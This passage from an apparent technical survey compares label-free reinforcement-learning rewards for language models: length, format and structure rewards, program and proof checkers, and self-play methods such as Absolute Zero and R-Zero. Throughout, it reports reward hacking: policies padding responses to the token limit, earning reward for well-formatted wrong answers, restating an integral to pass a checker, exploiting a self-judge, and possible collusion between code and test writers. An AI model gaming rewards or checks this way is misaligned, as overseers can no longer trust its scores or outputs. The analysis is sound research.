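The exact target length makes little difference within a broad range. On the 7B model, values of $p$ from 0.4 to 0.8 gave averages between 55.4% and 57.4%. Both extremes failed. With $p=1$, nothing discouraged long responses, and they quickly grew towards the limit. With $p=0.1$, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy rose early and then fell.

Xin and colleagues also replaced the smooth curve with two straight lines that have the same peak and endpoints. The average was 51.0%, slightly below format alone, so the length reward added nothing in that run. They take this as a sign that the precise shape is unimportant, but either the shape matters or differences of this size are mostly noise.

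A policy can exploit a length reward even when it is trained with labels. In another run, Xin and colleagues added $L/L_{\max}$ to the ordinary correctness reward. By the 54th update, 52.9% of responses reached the token limit.

Format rules can also destabilise training or reward wrong answers. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes a rule that required fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, to stop the model from adding gibberish. Training with this rule could collapse early. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) tests a small format reward on models that answer questions by searching for information. Adding it raised the best training reward from 0.314 to 0.358, but the best share of exactly correct answers during training fell from 21.9% to 20.5%. The policy was earning reward for well-formatted wrong answers. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*,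 a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making such extra rewards depend on a correct answer. Label-free training cannot do this because it has no labelled answers to check against.

### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge?

Xin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning brings out what a model already knows. Their main evidence is pass@64:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC |
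|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| Format only | 66.7% | 94.0% | 91.6% |
| Format and length | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92.8% |
| Labels | 73.3% | 94.4% | 90.4% |

On MATH-500, training raised greedy accuracy by more than 20 points but left pass@64 almost unchanged, so it mainly made the model more consistent. This also explains how a reward that doesn't measure mathematical correctness can raise a maths score.

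These results don't support the stronger claim that none of the rewards taught the model anything new. Two of the three benchmarks leave almost no room for improvement, because the untrained model already solves over 90% of the problems in 64 tries. On AIME, which does leave room, the label-trained model solved 22 problems and the untrained one solved 19. That difference could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that the two models are equally capable. Pass@64 also ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess counts as much as a sound solution. In addition, two models with the same total may solve different problems.

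The effects of reinforcement learning may depend on how long it runs. Du and colleagues found 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, but the original model could solve all 29 within 64 tries. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for another 2,000 updates after its performance seemed to have levelled off, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when answers were scored without regard to formatting. They interpret this as a modest real gain in reasoning.

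### Rewarding the structure of the reasoning

A format reward is based on the end of a response, and a length reward only on its length. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards how the reasoning moves between different kinds of step. Earlier studies had found that accurate reasoning tends to form a "small-world" network, with tightly connected neighbourhoods and short paths between distant points.

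SARL (structure-aware reinforcement learning) splits the reasoning into steps and uses a small separate model to turn each step into a vector. It then groups similar vectors, so that all the calculation steps, for example, might form one group. Each group becomes a node in a graph, and two nodes are connected if a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

$$\mathrm{SR}=\frac{C}{2}+\frac{1}{1+L}.$$

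Here $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes. $C$ is the clustering coefficient, the share of a node's neighbour pairs that are connected to each other, averaged over all nodes with at least two neighbours.

If a response plans, calculates, checks and stops, its graph is a chain of three nodes with $C=0$ and $L=4/3$, so the reward is about 0.43. If the response returns to planning after the check, the chain becomes a triangle with $C=1$ and $L=1$, and the reward rises to the maximum of 1, whether or not the extra step was useful.

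Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 933 old AIME problems and report averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with eight answers per problem. They also trained it with TTRL and EMPO:

| GRPO reward | AIME 2025 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 42.9% | 71.1% |
| Semantic agreement (EMPO) | 44.6% | 71.5% |
| Structure (SARL) | 45.8% | 72.2% |
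| Labels | 46.7% | 71.7% |

These are single runs, and the final scores for the four rewards are within about a point of each other. On Qwen3-8B, training with SARL gave an average of 70.2%, and training with labels gave 71.2%. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SARL raised the average only from 18.7% to 20.7%, while labels raised it to 23.3%. There is no direct comparison between SARL and the format-length reward.

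To test whether responses with high structure rewards tend to be correct, Wang and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each AIME 2025 problem and selected the one with the highest reward. This raised the untrained model's accuracy from 23.0% to 50.0%, which equals its pass@256, so the selected response was correct whenever any of the 256 was.

That is suspiciously good for a measure that doesn't use the answer. The untrained model's AIME responses averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the training limit of 8,192, so many probably ran out of space. Their average structure reward was only 0.16. Even a plain chain of five groups would earn 0.33, so many responses must have scored close to zero, perhaps because their reasoning was unfinished. If so, the structure reward partly measured whether responses were complete. Unfinished responses would also explain why SARL raised pass@256 from 50% to 80%,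 since a model can solve more problems by finishing more of its solutions, even if it gets no better at mathematics.

SARL's clearest advantage is that it can train on requests with no single right answer, where majority votes and boxed expressions are of little use. On WildBench, a set of real user requests graded by a language model, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 29.9 to 39.0, while DPO with preference labels reached 30.3 and EMPO 29.2. SARL's gain was 9.1 points with GPT-4o as the grader, but only 5.3 with GPT-5.6-sol and 1.8 with Claude-5-sonnet.

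## Can a program, a proof checker or ordinary text supply the reward?

A majority vote, a confidence score and a format check can all reward a wrong answer, because none of them tests whether the answer is correct. Solutions to some problems can be checked without a label, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

### Checking an integral at sample points

Integration is a clear case. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, used a short program that checks proposed integrals as the reward for GRPO.

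Suppose the problem is to integrate $x\cos x$ and the model answers $x\sin x+\cos x$. The program picks a random point between −10 and 10, say 2, and takes an interval of length 0.1 around it. If the answer is right, its value at 2.05 minus its value at 1.95 must equal the integral of $x\cos x$ between those points. Numerical integration gives −0.083, and so does the answer. If the model had made a sign error and answered $x\sin x-\cos x$, the difference would be 0.099. The program tests five points and accepts the answer if the relative error is at most 1% at each.

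This check is good but can accept wrong answers, such as the correct answer multiplied by 0.995. In early runs, models exploited it more simply by returning the integration symbol itself, which in effect restated the problem. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers.

A checker also doesn't help if the model never gets anything right, because a group in which every rollout fails gives GRPO no learning signal. Simonds and Yoshiyama built a test of 100 integrals that GPT-4o could solve but Llama 3.2 3B could not. When they trained the Llama model on ten similar problems, its test accuracy never rose above 3% and soon fell to zero. Their method, LADDER, therefore generates easier variants of each problem, then easier variants of those, until the model can solve some. Training on about 500 variants per problem raised accuracy from 1% to 82%. The same numerical check scored both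 training and test answers, so if the model learned to exploit flaws in the check, that could also have raised its test score.

The 2025 MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam is a better test, because Simonds and Yoshiyama compared the final answers with the official solutions. A 7B model already trained for reasoning rose from 50% to 73% on the exam's 20 questions. The paper's headline figure of 90% came from a further step, which they call TTRL (unrelated to the majority-vote method of the same name). For each question the model still got wrong, they generated about 800 variants and trained for another 100 updates. They counted the question as solved if any attempt along the way passed the numerical check, which is closer to pass@k than to pass@1.

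### One model writes the programs and the tests

A computer can run a program, but checking whether the program is correct still requires tests. Jiao and colleagues set the expected outputs by a vote among a model's programs. Later systems instead train the model to write better tests and better programs at the same time. Absolute Zero, a self-play system, runs code to find the answers to problems it writes.

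One of these is CURE, from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on every test. A program's reward is the number of human-supplied tests it passes, and a program that passes all of them counts as correct. The reward for a generated test depends on how well it separates correct programs from wrong ones:

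- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose six of the 16 programs are correct. A test earns +7 if all six pass it and seven of the wrong programs fail it. It earns 0 if every program passes it, and −4 if it rejects the correct programs and accepts four wrong ones.

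Generated tests are also useful after training, because the model can write several programs and submit the one that passes the most tests. Wang and colleagues work out when this succeeds. Let $p_u$ be the share of generated tests that are correct, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Adding tests then makes the choice more reliable only if

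$$p_u(1-p_{01})>(1-p_u)\,p_{00}.$$

Suppose only 30% of the tests are correct, and a wrong program passes 40% of the correct tests and 15% of the wrong ones. The left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.105, so a correct program still passes more tests than the wrong one, even though most of the tests are wrong. The wrong tests do little damage here because wrong programs rarely pass them.

Problems with yes-or-no outputs are riskier, because two wrong answers to the same input must match. If wrong programs passed half of the wrong tests, the right side would be 0.35, and adding tests would make the choice worse. The calculation also treats errors as independent, although the same model writes the programs and the tests. If the model misreads the problem, both may contain the same mistake.

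These are the LiveCodeBench results. The last column gives the accuracy when the model's own 16 tests choose among 16 programs:

| Model | Correct tests | One program | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.6% | 26.9% | 32.6% |
| After CURE | 57.7% | 31.2% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.7% | 33.5% | 45.1% |
| After CURE | 81.4% | 40.5% | 50.5% |

Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the share of generated tests that were correct rose by 37.8 points, while the accuracy of a single generated program rose by only 5.3 points.

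CURE needs human-supplied tests for training, though not correct programs, so it isn't label-free. In a separate experiment, a 4B model already trained with CURE wrote all the tests used to reward Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The gains were comparable to those from human-supplied tests, but the experiment still depended on labels indirectly because the 4B model had been trained with human-supplied tests.

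*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no human tests. It runs the model's programs on the model's tests and looks for a set of programs and tests that agree with each other. The simplest version selects the programs that pass the most tests. Selected programs get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

The system then picks one of the selected programs at random to stand in for a correct solution. A test earns 1 if this program passes it. A test that accepts everything would also earn 1, so a second reward measures how many "mutants" the test catches. These are copies of the program with a small deliberate bug, such as "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". The maximum for this second reward is 1 at the start of training and 1.5 at the end. A test that doesn't run loses a point.

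On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, ZeroCoder improved code generation by 14.5% and test generation by 15.6%. These gains are relative, so a 14.5% gain would take a model from 40% to 45.8%, and they can't be compared with CURE's gains in percentage points. Fan and colleagues also found that a fixed selection rule becomes less suitable as the programs and tests change during training. Readjusting the rule with ten labelled problems increased the gains to 21.6% and 24.3%. Ten labels cost little, so this is a good argument for using a few labels instead of none.

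Testing against mutants can't show whether the selected program solves the right problem. If it solves the wrong one, a test that matches its behavior exactly can still catch every mutant and earn the full reward.

Training one model to write both programs and tests can also encourage collusion. If the model sees a program before writing its tests, it can write easy tests that the program will pass. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, avoid this by training two separate models and rewarding the test writer when programs fail. But the easiest way to make a program fail is to write a test with the wrong expected output, so they check every test against a known correct program. The method therefore still needs labels.

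### A majority vote with a proof checker

Mathematical answers rarely come with a simple numerical check, but a computer can check a formal proof. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify line by line. They combine it with a majority vote:

1. The policy writes eight responses, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
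2. A second model translates the problem and the candidate answer into a Lean statement. A third model checks that the translation keeps the original meaning.
3. A fourth model makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
4. If a proof succeeds, responses with the candidate answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

A failed attempt doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because the translation or the proof search may have failed. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the weakness of voting, while giving everyone zero would teach the policy nothing. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback reward that favours the more popular minority answers. If a share $\alpha$ of the group gave the majority answer, response $i$ gets

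$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\,\alpha(1-\alpha) & \text{if it gave the majority answer},\\ \alpha\,(z_i-\bar z)+c\,\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_i$ is the share of the other minority responses that agree with response $i$, $\bar z$ is the average of these shares, and $c$ is 0.01. The rewards always add up to zero.

Suppose that four of eight responses to the question about the divisors of 360 end in 6, three in the correct answer, 24, and one in 12. Lean cannot prove that the answer is 6, so the fallback applies:

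| Final answer | Responses | Reward for each | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| 24 | 3 | +0.0858 | +0.84 |
| 12 | 1 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

This works well because the correct answer came second. However, the rejected majority gets almost no penalty, while the lone response gets the largest. If 12 had been correct, the update would have pushed the policy away from it.

When the minority answers all differ from one another, as in the earlier group with three 10s and five other answers, the fallback leaves only the tiny penalty on the majority. GRPO's normalization scales this up to an advantage of −1.29 for each 10 and +0.77 for each other answer, which are the majority-vote advantages with the signs reversed. The correct answer, 12, becomes more likely, but so do four wrong ones. If all eight responses agree, every reward is zero, so the fallback can't correct a unanimous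 mistake.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on the MATH problems. The mathematics scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, GSM8K and AMC:

| Test and model | Before | Majority vote | JURY-RL | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.2% | 34.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6% | 31.4% | 32.8% | 32.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 43.1% | 46.9% | 48.4% |
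| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 4.6% | 14.3% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.0% | 8.1% | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 18.4% | 14.7% | 12.8% |
| CRUXEval, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 7.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| CRUXEval, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 32.5% |
| CRUXEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4% | 52.2% | 54.4% | 53.7% |

JURY-RL beat majority voting on mathematics for all three models and came close to training with labels. On code, JURY-RL was slightly better at predicting what a program does, but for two of the three models, majority voting was better at writing programs.

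The experiments with other fallbacks give a reason for caution. On Qwen2.5-7B, giving no reward after a failed proof averaged 43.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the full JURY-RL method. Falling back on the majority vote averaged 34.2%, while ordinary majority voting averaged 41.4%. By the paper's formulas, these last two rewards are identical, because the majority answer earns 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. Unless the code differed in some other way, two runs with the same reward ended about 7 points apart, which is more than JURY-RL's 2.5-point lead over majority voting on this model.

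### The cost and errors of translation

Lean's proof check is extremely reliable, but it applies only to the statement Lean is given. The translator produced a valid Lean statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems, so the method can use a smaller share of the harder problems.

A failed translation only triggers the fallback, but a wrong one can lead Lean to prove the wrong answer. For example, if the translation of the divisor question left out 360 itself, Lean could correctly prove that the answer is 23. The model that compares the translation with the original is supposed to catch such errors but sometimes misses them.

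On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed the whole process were correct, and 88.0% of correct answers passed. When a language model with 72 billion parameters judged the answers instead, the figures were 75.9% and 96.1%. Lean accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more correct ones. At the last checkpoint of one run on Qwen2.5-7B, the process accepted 70.7% of majority answers, although only 67.9% of them were correct.

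Verification also slows training. A step that took about 100 seconds with labels took about 300 with Lean when all the answers were new. The system stores its verdicts, so the extra time falls as answers repeat. JURY-RL needs no labelled answers, but it gets a lot of help from larger models. Its translator, meaning checker and prover each have about 32 billion parameters, while the largest policy in the main experiments has seven billion.

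### A model that checks its own arithmetic

Without an external checker, a model can try to judge its own answers. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 82 from 25, 3 and 7 (25 × 3 + 7). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. Both models were much more accurate when rewarded according to their own verdicts than when rewarded for low trajectory-level entropy.

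The judge's verdicts were often wrong. Around the 200th update, the share of correct rewards fell as the policy began to exploit the judge. The share later recovered and stayed above 50%, while true accuracy kept rising. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two wordings of the judging prompt, while a version trained to follow instructions learned with both and went from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

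He and colleagues take this as support for external rewards, but a model judging its own answers is not an independent checker. A few lines of code can score every Countdown answer correctly, however bad the policy is at arithmetic. More generally, Yang and colleagues note that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they rely less on independent evidence. The Countdown result shows that self-judgement can work when checking is very easy, but it provides little evidence about problems where checking a solution is nearly as hard as finding one.

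### Rewards from unlabelled text

Ordinary text can also supply a reward, because a model's prediction of what comes next can be checked against the text itself. Language models already learn to predict the next token in pre-training. Reinforcement pre-training (RPT) turns this prediction into a reinforcement-learning task and, as He and colleagues describe it, rewards the model when it predicts the next token correctly. A related method, RLPT, works with longer segments of text.

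RLP, another method in their survey, has the model write some reasoning before it predicts the next token. The reward is the information gain, meaning how much the reasoning helped. One natural way to write this is

$$r=\log p(\text{next token}\mid\text{text, reasoning})-\log p(\text{next token}\mid\text{text}).$$

Suppose a passage reads "The positive divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and", and the next token is "12". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.6 without reasoning and 0.9 with it, the reward is $\log(0.9/0.6)\approx 0.41$. If the reasoning instead lowers the probability to 0.3, the reward is about −0.69. The calculation is close to VeriFree's, but it uses the next piece of text in place of a labelled answer.

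Ordinary text is an attractive source of rewards because so much of it is available. He et al. argue that these rewards can keep providing new information after a model's existing knowledge is exhausted. Their experiments don't test this, because Countdown is the only external reward they try, so their argument rests on the supply of text rather than a measured gain in reasoning.

The next token is also a weaker target than a correct answer. Many sentences have several good continuations, and a reward for matching one of them can penalize the others. If the text contains a mistake, the model earns the reward by predicting the mistake.

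## Can a model train on problems it writes itself?

Most of the rewards described so far don't need labelled answers, but someone still has to collect the problems, and a model that can solve them all needs new ones. In self-play, the model writes the problems as well as solving them.

### A proposer and a solver

A proposer writes a problem, and a solver attempts it several times. The two can be separate models or one model with two prompts. A program or a vote scores the attempts. The solver's reward depends on its own answers, and the proposer's depends on how well the solver did. After both are updated, the proposer writes new problems for the slightly better solver.

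The hard part is designing the proposer's reward. A proposer rewarded when the solver succeeds would learn to write trivial problems such as 1 + 1, and one rewarded when the solver fails would learn to write impossible or meaningless ones. Neither kind is useful because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which applies self-play to optimization problems, discards such groups. The proposer therefore needs a reward for problems that the solver solves only some of the time.

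### Absolute Zero: one program, three problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, build their problems from Python programs, because a computer can find the right answer by running the program. One model plays both roles. Suppose the proposer writes a function that counts divisors:

```python
def f(n):
    return sum(1 for d in range(1, n + 1) if n % d == 0)
```

It also supplies an input, 12. The executor, which runs the code, returns 6. The program, input and output can now form three kinds of problem:

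- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input 12 and has to predict the output, 6.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output 6 and has to find an input. The executor runs the program on the solver's answer, so 12 is correct, but so are 18 and 20.
- **Induction.** The solver sees a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 1 → 1, 4 → 3 and 12 → 6, and has to write the program. The executor tests it on hidden pairs, such as 7 → 2 and 360 → 24, so a program that only stores the visible pairs fails.

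The executor also filters out unusable problems. It runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if it crashes, uses certain risky software packages or gives two different outputs.

If $s$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A proposal gets −1 if the executor rejects it. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong but correctly formatted one, and −1 for a badly formatted one.

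This reward is highest for the hardest problems that the solver solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues write that it is highest for problems of moderate difficulty. A problem solved in four of eight attempts gets 0.5, and one solved in only one attempt gets 0.875. A problem that is never solved gets 0, so a single lucky guess can raise its reward from 0 to 0.875.

Training began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training. The Qwen and Llama models had already learned from large amounts of human-written code, and people chose the three problem types.

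These are average scores before and after training, on three code benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average across the two scores rose to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems averaged 48.6%, but that model still led on mathematics, with 41.6%. The mathematics gains are striking for a model that practised only on code, though part of them may be ability it already had and seldom used, because the Coder models specialize in programming and started with unusually low mathematics scores. The general Qwen2.5-7B reached 46.8% overall, almost the same as Alibaba's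 own instruction-tuned version at 46.7%. The Llama model gained little and also wrote some alarming passages about outsmarting people.

The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, suggest that varied problems matter more than a trained proposer:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
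| Proposer not trained | 54.8% | 36.0% | 45.4% |
| No past problems in the proposer's prompt | 54.4% | 33.1% | 43.8% |
| No induction problems | 54.2% | 33.3% | 43.8% |
| Deduction problems only | 54.6% | 32.0% | 43.3% |

*CompassPlay* (2026) repeats the comparison between trained and untrained proposers on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with slightly different benchmarks. Training the proposer raised the average on code from 55.0% to 56.9% but did not improve mathematics (47.7% with training, 48.0% without). There was only one run without proposer training, so these small differences are weak evidence. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from solving executor-checked problems, whether or not the proposer has been trained to choose them.

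### R-Zero: no executor

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore use a majority vote. They start with two copies of a model and train them in turn, first the proposer and then the solver. The solver answers each proposed mathematics question ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

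$$r=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the same batch. The reward is highest when exactly half of the answers agree. The table compares this with Absolute Zero's reward, where a success is a correct answer instead of a matching one:

| Successes in ten | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
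| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with a theoretical result that the solver's potential to learn has a lower bound proportional to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is greatest at one half. But in this setup the solver would be learning the majority answer, which may be wrong. The solver's answers may also be split because the question is flawed. For example, if a question asks how many divisors 12 has without saying whether negative ones count, half of the answers might be 6 and half 12, and the proposer would get the full reward for an unclear question.

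The trained proposer then writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and trains the solver on them with GRPO, using the majority answers as labels. This filter removes easy questions and some ambiguous ones. Without it, Qwen3-4B-Base scored about six points lower on tests of general reasoning.

A round contains 15 solver updates. The table shows the average of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks, and how often GPT-4o and Gemini, two stronger models, agreed with the majority answers used as labels:

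| Round | Mathematics | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5% | – | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Qwen3-8B-Base followed the same pattern, rising from 49.2% to 53.4% in round one and to 54.7% by round three. Some of the gain didn't require a trained proposer, since questions from an untrained one brought the 4B model to 44.4% and the 8B model to 51.9%.

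The questions got harder. By GPT-4o's judgement, the first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. Harder questions also made the vote less reliable. The two judges' estimates of its reliability differ by as much as 14 points, partly because they assessed different samples, so the exact levels are uncertain, but both sets of estimates decline steadily.

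Wrong labels only partly explain the later drop in performance. A 0.6B-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4B model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. When one 4B model played both roles, it also peaked in the first round, and its labels were less accurate throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

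Running R-Zero before reinforcement learning on labelled problems gave a final score 2.35 points higher than the labelled training alone.

### Games as a source of problems

The rules of a game determine the winner, so no one has to write an answer for each position. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model by having it play against itself in text versions of three two-player games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The winner gets a reward of 1, the loser gets −1, and both players get 0 for a draw. The opponent is always about as good as the player, so the difficulty adjusts as the model improves.

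Self-play needs a baseline that accounts for the seat, because one seat may be easier to win from. SPIRAL keeps a running average of the rewards for each game and seat, and subtracts it from the result. If the first player's average is 0.3, for instance, a win (+1) from that seat gives an advantage of 0.7 and a loss (−1) gives −1.3. Without these separate averages, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

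Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, none of which involve these games. They also trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B:

| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
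| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Liu and colleagues think that training on poker improves mathematics scores because some habits of reasoning carry over. A player holding the lowest card in Kuhn poker can compare folding, which loses one chip, with calling a bet, which loses two, and the same case-by-case analysis works on equations. GPT-4.1 classified games and mathematics solutions from late in training, and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These frequencies fit the explanation, but they don't establish that the habits caused the higher scores.

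Another possibility is that the games teach models how to present their answers. The models put their moves in the same LaTeX box that mathematics graders usually look for, and the gains were much smaller for the two models that already had instruction or reasoning training. However, presentation can't easily explain why the choice of opponent mattered. Training against random moves made the model collapse, and training against a fixed Gemini model gave smaller gains on the reasoning benchmarks. By the end, the model was beating Gemini in 62.5% of games, so it had probably learned to exploit that opponent.

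The variety of games contributed surprisingly little. Kuhn poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, only 1.1 points below training on all three.

In *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes new games. People supply three templates with fixed code for rewards and hidden information, and the model fills in the rules for legal moves, the next position and the winner. A second model from a different family then implements the same written rules without seeing the first version. If the two versions ever give different results from the same random seeds, the game is rejected. This produced 26 new games and, with changes to rules, board sizes and notation, 336 variants.

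Training with GameSmith raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 45.5% to 64.9% on 13 reasoning benchmarks, but most of the gain depended on imitating a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. Imitating Qwen3-32B's games against itself brought the smaller model to 62.5%, and self-play then added 2.4 points. Imitating the same amount of Qwen3-32B's play on SPIRAL's three games gave 60.6%, and imitating its work on reasoning problems outside games gave 60.8%. GameSmith's games are therefore better training material, but only by about two points.

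### Questions from documents

A proposer can also take its answers from existing text. In SPICE, it reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in that document. The answer is then as reliable as the text and the proposer's reading of it, and the solver no longer has to vote on its own labels. The proposer's reward for a valid question is

$$r=\exp\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right),$$

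where $v$ is the variance of the solver's results. If each answer counts as 1 or 0, the variance is highest, at 0.25, when half of the answers are correct. The reward is then 1, compared with 0.28 when one answer in ten is correct and 0.04 when all of them are.

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) compare SPICE with other forms of self-play on nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. Their own method, R-Few, mixes in some human examples. General-Reasoner trained on 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web.

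| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| SPICE | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| R-Few, 1% of the web questions | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few, 5% of the web questions | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3% | 56.0% |

SPICE did best among the methods without labelled questions. Its documents probably give it an advantage on broad knowledge tests, since Absolute Zero practises only on code and R-Zero only on mathematics. The figures for SPICE and Absolute Zero come from SPICE's own paper, so small differences from the other rows may be due to differences in setup. Problems can also be based on images, as in *MM-Zero* (2026), which adds a third role for writing code that draws the images.

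### Why self-play stalls

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the outputs of programs it wrote, with and without a filter on the programs. The filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They rewarded the solver either for the correct output or for agreement with its other answers. As a control, they repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where every valid expression has exactly one whole number as its output:

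| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct output | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding the correct output. Without it, training in Python failed even when answers were checked against the executor, because the training set filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on details such as how the computer displays decimals. The tiny language can't produce such programs, and the solver rewarded for correct outputs stayed near its starting accuracy there.

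Bad problems do more harm under an agreement reward, because a unanimous wrong answer earns the full reward. Small filtering errors were hard to notice from test accuracy. When the filter admitted 5% of failing programs, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test problems stayed at about 67%. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of failing programs, but fell to 0.4% when it admitted 40%.

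Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Their results support this for programs, where running the code twice can expose many bad problems. R-Zero has no equally good filter, because agreement among solvers does not reliably show whether a question is clear.

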